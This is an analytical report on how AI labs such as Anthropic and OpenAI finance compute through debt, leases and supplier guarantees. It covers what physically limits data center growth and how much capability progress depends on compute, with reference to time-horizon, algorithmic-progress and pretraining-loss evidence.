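The larger part of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company created for this deal borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can sell the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining loss, up to a reported $29 billion. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the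 chips arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the equipment they could sell.

The debt has three classes, and the B class is the last to be repaid.

| Class of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The gap of 2.75 points between A2 and B gives a rough idea of how risky lenders considered Anthropic. If a default would cost the B lenders half of what they were owed, the higher rate compensates them for about a 5% chance of default each year, or 23% over the five-year lease. If they would lose everything, it compensates them for about a 2.5% chance each year, or 12% over the lease. Lenders also want a reward for taking risk, so their own estimates of the chance of default were probably lower.

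The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. A developer builds each site with borrowed money, the cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI attributes this high rate partly to the risk of construction delays.

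These deals are good evidence that lenders will finance compute against revenue that a lab doesn't yet have. If Anthropic's rent repays the whole $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, the rent comes to about $8.2 billion a year. That would have been nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the plan, but a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. Investors agreed to much of the financing before revenue surged.

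The deals provide much less evidence about how far such lending can grow. Only 13% of the TPU debt depends on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips alone, and the rest relies on Broadcom's credit. Forkast describes a preliminary second deal, worth $36 billion, with the same structure. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the first deal's price, the chips would cost up to $690 billion, and if Broadcom provided the same proportion of support, its exposure could reach $580 billion. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because it falls as the labs pay rent, but still many times larger than in the first deal.

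Nvidia has already reduced its support for OpenAI. In early 2026 it took a $30 billion stake, down from the $100 billion in its letter of intent, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August it cut a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026).

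The smaller guarantee may reflect caution about timing more than doubts about the project. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that it covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. That is at most $28 billion per gigawatt. If the original $250 billion was for the whole campus of 8 to 10 gigawatts, it came to about the same, $25–31 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would then have roughly halved the capacity it guaranteed in advance while keeping its support per gigawatt about the same. OpenAI may still get the later phases, but it can't count on the same backing for them.

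Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This conclusion applies to deals of tens of billions of dollars, made while revenue was rising quickly and suppliers were willing to share the risk. It does not cover what lenders would do in a slowdown.

### What Anthropic's commitments predict

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is a poor guide to its compute in any particular year, because the contracts run for up to two decades. The dates EconoTimes reports are more useful.

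| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion if spread over 15 years |

Half of the committed total falls after 2030. The commitments through 2030 imply much slower growth than Anthropic has had so far. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would spend about $85 billion over the following twelve months, and its commitments already cover 83% of that. The year after, it would spend about $340 billion, almost three times the average annual commitment for those years.

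Commitments are therefore a good forecast for about a year ahead. Beyond that they are closer to a minimum, since Anthropic can sign more contracts. It has already arranged for more TPUs from Google for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. The filing's table of obligations does not include this arrangement.

But a commitment is a reliable minimum only if neither side can easily cancel it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the firmest contracts, which require Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Together, these average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall, but it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

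Other contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time. Anthropic has since expanded its deals with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026).

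Anthropic can afford the $70.7 billion in payments due by September 2027. At the end of September it had almost twice that amount, $131.9 billion, in cash and short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. It also offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the later commitments depend on revenue from customers who can leave at any time.

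### How OpenAI's plans have changed

OpenAI's long-range spending figures have moved up and down by hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 the company spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments. By February 2026 it was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to a CNBC report cited by Futurism. In July it raised this forecast to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). If some of the $1.4 trillion was due after 2030, the drop to $600 billion overstates the cut.

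These revisions change the implied growth rate less than the totals suggest. Suppose each total covers 2026 through 2030 and spending starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI budgeted for 2026. With a constant growth factor g, the total is:

total = $50 billion × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

| Total through 2030 | Growth factor after 2026 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× | $220 billion |
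| $750 billion | 1.57× | $300 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | 1.94× | $710 billion |

Even the largest total implies that OpenAI's spending will less than double each year, after roughly tripling each year until now. The labs' plans therefore contradict any forecast that extends recent growth in compute to 2030. These plans could be too low, as Anthropic's revenue projections were, and OpenAI raised its forecast by a quarter within five months. But OpenAI would have to raise its total to about $6 trillion to keep tripling its spending through 2030.

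OpenAI's nearer-term targets are more ambitious. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5× a year. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, after candidates who favor restricting data centers won in the US elections.

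### From announcement to working chips

OpenAI has announced far more capacity than it has in use. Its contracts with Oracle cover 6 gigawatts, most of it still in development, and its contract with Amazon covers another 2 gigawatts, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. The Ohio campus would add 8 gigawatts according to Lilly, or 10 according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A site in Georgia would add 3.2 gigawatts. Together these come to about 20 gigawatts, ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

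Anthropic's position is similar. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from the company's deals that its capacity could grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, though it warned that the timing is imprecise. Reaching 30 gigawatts in four to five years would require growth of 1.7× to 2× a year. OpenAI's annual growth factor has been about a third higher for computing power than for electric power. If the same holds for Anthropic, its compute would grow 2.3× to 2.6× a year, compared with average growth of roughly 4× a year in its spending.

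The lag between a deal and working chips depends mostly on whether the building already exists.

| Deal | Announced or signed | First capacity | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents SpaceX's existing data centers | May 2026 | May 2026 | Less than a month |
| Anthropic orders several gigawatts of TPUs | April 2026 | From 2027 | At least 9 months |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |
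| Anthropic leases 401 megawatts in Kentucky | By July 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 6 to 30 months |
| OpenAI builds 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia | July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months or more |

Anthropic (2026) gave the TPU dates when it announced the deal, and Cape Fear Advisors found the Kentucky lease in a filing by the developer, TeraWulf. The Microsoft date is the start of the spending period, used as a proxy for when the first capacity opens. The Georgia dates come from now財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026), which also reports that construction there will continue until 2032. A forecast that counts all 3.2 gigawatts from the first opening in 2028 could therefore include the last of that capacity four years too early.

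Installing the chips is quick compared with the other steps. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. But chipmakers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the equipment, so some chips counted as sold aren't working yet. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were working if the average lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

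Longer lags have a large effect when compute is growing fast. If a lab's compute would have quadrupled in a year but every delivery slips by six months, its compute only doubles, because the lab ends the year with what it would have had halfway through. If the lag then stops lengthening, growth returns to 4× a year, but the lab stays six months behind its original path.

### The cloud companies' capital spending

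Capex guidance from the largest cloud companies has been steadier than the labs' long-range totals. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the cloud companies' forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
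| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The combined forecast rose by about 14% during the year, a small revision compared with OpenAI's. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. Guidance is more reliable than a lab's long-range plan partly because it covers only the current year, for which companies have already ordered most of the equipment.

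The companies have given only general indications of their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion, 1.37 times the 2026 figure. If each dollar buys 1.45 times as much computing power, they would add about twice as much compute in 2027 as in 2026. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth implies a larger increase, about 2.5×, but its customers also include smaller cloud companies and governments.

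Capex does not include all the money going into data centers. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Neither the cloud companies' capex nor the labs' leases cover the whole market, and adding them together would count some equipment twice.

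The cloud companies are also using up their spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Raising capex from $730 billion to $1 trillion would cost another $270 billion. Growing profits can cover part of that, but the companies will have to borrow or raise much of the rest. They can do this more easily than the labs can, but not for long if capex keeps growing at recent rates.

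The only cut to this guidance so far came from construction delays. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, although it had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). It then lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because some computing capacity it rents from smaller companies won't arrive until the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Business Insider used satellite images to trace the delays to the suppliers' building sites, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

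IREN, one of the smaller cloud companies, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The delayed $5 billion is only 3% of Microsoft's annual capex, but it is still evidence that physical supply can limit compute growth, because Microsoft had the money and was ready to spend it.

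### The labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026 it calculated how long they could keep outgrowing world supply by gaining share:

share after t years = starting share × (growth factor of the labs ÷ growth factor of the world)^t

If the labs hold 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share rises by a third annually. It reaches 41% in mid-2028 and 84% at the end of 2030. It would pass 100% about eight months later, which is impossible, so before then the labs' growth has to either slow to the world's rate or raise that rate.

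The timing depends heavily on the two growth factors.

| Labs' growth | World growth | Years to 40% | Years to 60% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 4× | 2× | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but additions to it have recently grown by only about 2.5× a year. If that rate persists, the stock's growth will slow toward it. Labs that kept quadrupling their compute each year would then hold 60% of the total by the spring of 2028, a year and a half earlier than if the world's stock kept tripling.

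The practical ceiling is well below 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and both use much of it for their own models, advertising and recommendations. Other companies use compute to run open models or build AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid some of these users, and Google has chosen to supply Anthropic with chips it could have kept. But Google's own lab competes with Anthropic, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned that its suppliers could put their own needs first.

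Once the labs can no longer gain share, their growth depends on total production. Their growth would slow modestly at first, from 4× a year to 3× or 2.5×. To sustain 4× growth, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year, assuming each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year. World spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than 15% of the current world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

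### Chips, electricity and buildings

Jensen Huang estimated in the late summer of 2026 that the supply of AI chips met only about 70% of demand, as 鲍 and 张 report. That puts demand at 1.43 times supply. If supply grows 75% a year, as Nvidia's revenue forecast suggests, it would reach that level in under eight months, but demand is also growing. The true gap could be smaller than Huang's figure because customers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need.

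After an AI processor is made, a packaging plant has to join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it in use. A shortage of either packaging capacity or memory can hold up finished processors. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency named packaging, memory, power equipment and grid connection delays as limits on data center growth.

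Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency projected data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the 500 terawatt-hour increase. That is 375 terawatt-hours a year, or an average load of 43 gigawatts. If AI data centers draw 80% of their maximum power on average, this would support about 54 gigawatts of new capacity.

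If OpenAI and Anthropic complete their deals by 2030, they would use almost all of the new data center capacity the agency expects the world to connect by then. Anthropic's path to 30 gigawatts and OpenAI's four projects come to about 50 gigawatts, which would leave little for Google, Meta, Chinese developers and everyone else. Either the labs will build less than they have announced by 2030, or the world will connect new data centers faster than the agency expects. The agency expects that some projects won't be built, because plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

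Developers can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans gas-powered data centers and will pay for the fuel. On-site generation reduces demand on the grid but increases demand for generators and pipelines, which also have delays.

Buildings may be the tightest limit at present. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first custom chip in its 2027 fiscal year, but according to 鲍 and 张 it has cautioned that land, power and building shells will determine when the capacity opens. Microsoft's experience supports this claim, although a chip supplier has some reason to blame construction for delays. More money can't remove this limit quickly, because a developer that starts a site today will seldom open it before 2028.

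Construction times also seem to be getting longer as projects grow. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, whereas OpenAI's Georgia site will take about six, with at least a year and a half before the first few hundred megawatts are ready. These projects differ too much in size to show whether similar buildings are taking longer. But the time to build a gigawatt of capacity matters more for forecasting compute than the time to finish an ordinary building, because only the largest sites can supply the capacity the labs have planned for the end of the decade.

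### The limit now and by 2030

For the next year or so, physical supply will probably be the main limit on how much compute the leading labs get. Anthropic has the cash for its coming payments, yet it paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. If money were the main limit, prices would be more likely to fall as buyers dropped out. More revenue in 2027 would therefore add little to total supply that year, though it could help one lab outbid other users for existing chips.

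Finance already matters more for OpenAI. It spends about $1.40 on compute for every dollar of revenue, its revenue has been flat since September, and some of its largest projects depend on guarantees from suppliers. Even if power and chips became plentiful, OpenAI might not be able to pay for all the capacity it has announced.

By 2030 money could become the main limit for the whole industry. If by 2028 or 2029 the labs have the largest share of world compute they can practically obtain, further growth would require higher total spending, from a base of $1 trillion or more. If spending grew 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, nearly four times the labs' combined revenue on Erdil's path. If it grew 20% a year, it would reach $1.7 trillion, which a mix of AI revenue, advertising profits and debt could more plausibly support. At that rate, with chips improving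 1.45× a year, new computing capacity would grow about 1.7× a year.

Electricity could impose a similar limit first in regions with crowded grids. Financial and physical limits are hard to separate in advance, because a company that can't get power also stops borrowing to build. Rising compute rental prices and late data center openings would indicate a shortage of physical supply, while labs canceling capacity that was ready on time would suggest that they had run short of money or customers.

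## How far capability follows compute

OpenAI's plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly through 2030 than it has so far. How much this would slow its models' progress depends on whether finding better algorithms also requires more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, and conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving them would reduce compute growth from 4× a year to 2× and lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from 7 months to 14.

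### The derivation

A model's time horizon, Y, depends on its effective compute, written here as A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve according to an equation that economists use for research in general:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that a lab uses for experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. After a transition of some months, the two rates settle into a fixed ratio:

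growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of time horizons is then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under this equation, that is possible only if γ was also constant, which the argument so far had not established. With γ constant, everything that multiplies g is a fixed number, so a change in compute growth produces a proportional change in time-horizon growth.

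Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ ÷ β to be 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing 4× a year, these values imply that time horizons grow 3.4× a year. METR measured growth of about 3.3× a year from 2019 to 2025.

Only about half of this growth comes directly from larger training runs. The rest comes from better algorithms, which count as an effect of compute because compute is the equation's only input. If algorithms improved just as fast without extra compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 26% instead of 50%.

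### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models that use the same algorithms and differ only in scale should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. The slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores.

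The researchers fitted 30 data points, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but using one slope for all of them. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The points leveled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, R² rose to 0.949.

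This is limited support. Larger models in a family nearly always do better, so a fairly high R² was likely anyway. A curve in which γ shrinks as compute grows fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, the assumption that doubles the predicted effect of a slowdown.

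The same framework gives an estimate of 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9× to 37×. The point estimate is close to others listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which range from just under 3× to about 4×. The interval is wide because the time-horizon data constrain the estimate only loosely.

### Delays under OpenAI's projection

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and then slows. After 2030, they held compute growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

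The slowdown moves the date when AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. More demanding milestones slip further because more of the way to them lies in the slow period:

delay = (original date − start of slowdown) × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later is delayed by one year, and a milestone due five years later is delayed by five. Milestones due before 2028 are not delayed. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast time horizons grow before the slowdown.

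If γ shrinks as compute grows, as the better-fitting curve suggests, the delays get longer. AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI has since revised its plans, and its latest total is $750 billion through 2030. This implies that its compute will grow about 2.3× a year after 2026, compared with 4.4× if its spending kept tripling. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would then double every 12 or 13 months, rather than every 7 months at the faster pace.

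### People and AI agents as research inputs

The main objection to this forecast is that compute isn't the only input to research. People have ideas, write code and decide which experiments to run, and AI agents now do part of that work. Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their model and acknowledge that it would apply only until a software-only singularity began.

An appendix adds human researchers to the equation for algorithms, replacing E with a mix of compute and labor, E^(1−α) × L^α. It sets α at 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labor twice the weight of compute, and assumes that staff grows 1.6× a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, time-horizon growth falls by about 45%.

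This is surprisingly close to 50% for an equation that gives labor so much weight, because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute and so labor contributes little to growth. AI agents could change that, because their numbers can rise very quickly. Li estimates that a unit of compute can also run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as it could a year earlier, so a lab that quadrupled its compute in that time could run about seven times as many.

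The table applies the formula to several cases. In the rows with agents, they do all of the research labor.

| Research labor | Time-horizon growth if compute grows 4× | If compute grows 2× | Fall in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 3.4× | 1.8× | 50% |
| People, growing 1.6× a year | 2.6× | 1.7× | 43% |
| Agents, growing 7× a year regardless of compute | 4.0× | 2.7× | 30% |
| Agents, growing in step with compute | 4.0× | 2.2× | 44% |

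AI agents that do research weaken the link between compute and capability much less once the calculation accounts for the chips they run on, because a lab that gets fewer chips can run fewer agents. But the table counts agents without adjusting for their skill. If each generation of agents is better at research than the last, research labor can grow faster than the number of chips, and a shortage of compute would matter less.

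Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, according to a summary in METR's list of research *Notes*. In July 2026, Whitfill and METR's Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether AI's contribution to AI research could become self-sustaining, the question that the 2025 model excluded.

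### Whether compute can explain faster progress

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the 2019–2025 trend. *METR Time Horizons* reports updated figures in which they double about every 3.5 months on recent models, or grow roughly 10× a year. For compute to explain this under the proportional rule, research compute would have to grow about 14× a year instead of 4×. But OpenAI's computing power grew only 4.5× in 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending grew just under fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

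The growth rate is becoming harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But no plausible measurement error would turn 10× into 3.3×.

Compute could still explain the acceleration if labs changed how they used it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning rapidly catching up with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% of a model's training compute to half of it while pretraining stays the same, compute for reinforcement learning grows 99-fold but total compute only about doubles. A lab can make this change only once, and the commenter estimated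 that it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year, after which growth would again depend on total compute.

Benchmark results fit this explanation fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, with a trend about two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

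Anthropic's acceleration is more recent and harder to attribute to compute. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If this index followed the proportional rule, compute would have had to grow about 14× a year instead of 4×. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers saw Anthropic's internal compute data and were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

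The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AIs doing research caused the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Each lab has so far sped up only once, and Anthropic, whose progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

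METR partly agrees about the timing, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but the main evidence for this is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models don't fit that reading. A second acceleration at Anthropic, without a new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence for a feedback loop.

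Even a doubling in speed would not show that compute has stopped mattering. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the finding counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra research labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The finding does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the acceleration to several times the present pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

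### The pretraining-loss record

OpenAI published a more direct record of its training progress on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and proposed tracking how well they do it. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51.

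*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

The curve has steepened, though steady growth in compute should have flattened it. Under the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor as compute rises, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

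The sevenfold ratio exaggerates the change, however, because the earlier period was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On the two fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, and more than 60% of that fall came in the last nine months. Loss fell by an average of just under 0.05 a year over the whole period, so the recent pace is a little over three times the average.

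*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that compute and human effort explain the fall in loss, without any research done by AI, and that their effects arrived late and all together. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and then train on compute that it had been unable to use well before. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, when OpenAI should have used up any backlog, this explanation will look much weaker.

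The measurements may also have flaws. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

The larger problem for this question is that the chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training operations. That would show how much of the fall in loss since February came from larger runs, and how much came from OpenAI getting a lower loss from the same compute. Without that chart, the record shows that pretraining has sped up, but not how much compute and algorithms each contributed.

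Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as seems likely, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

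Capability might keep rising for some time even if pretraining runs stopped growing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that further training of existing base models would be enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. If they are right, a lab could reach that milestone without the much larger pretraining runs that its future revenue might pay for, though it would still need compute for reinforcement learning.

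### Algorithms that depend on scale

Algorithmic progress can depend on compute even if experiments need little of it, because some methods work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A lab without enough compute for the larger run would gain little from the technique.

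Erdil used this possibility as a reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. Davidson accepts that it weakens the feedback loop but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so the companies' figures include little of the gain from scale. Neither side can settle this with public data, and Davidson asks the companies to publish theirs.

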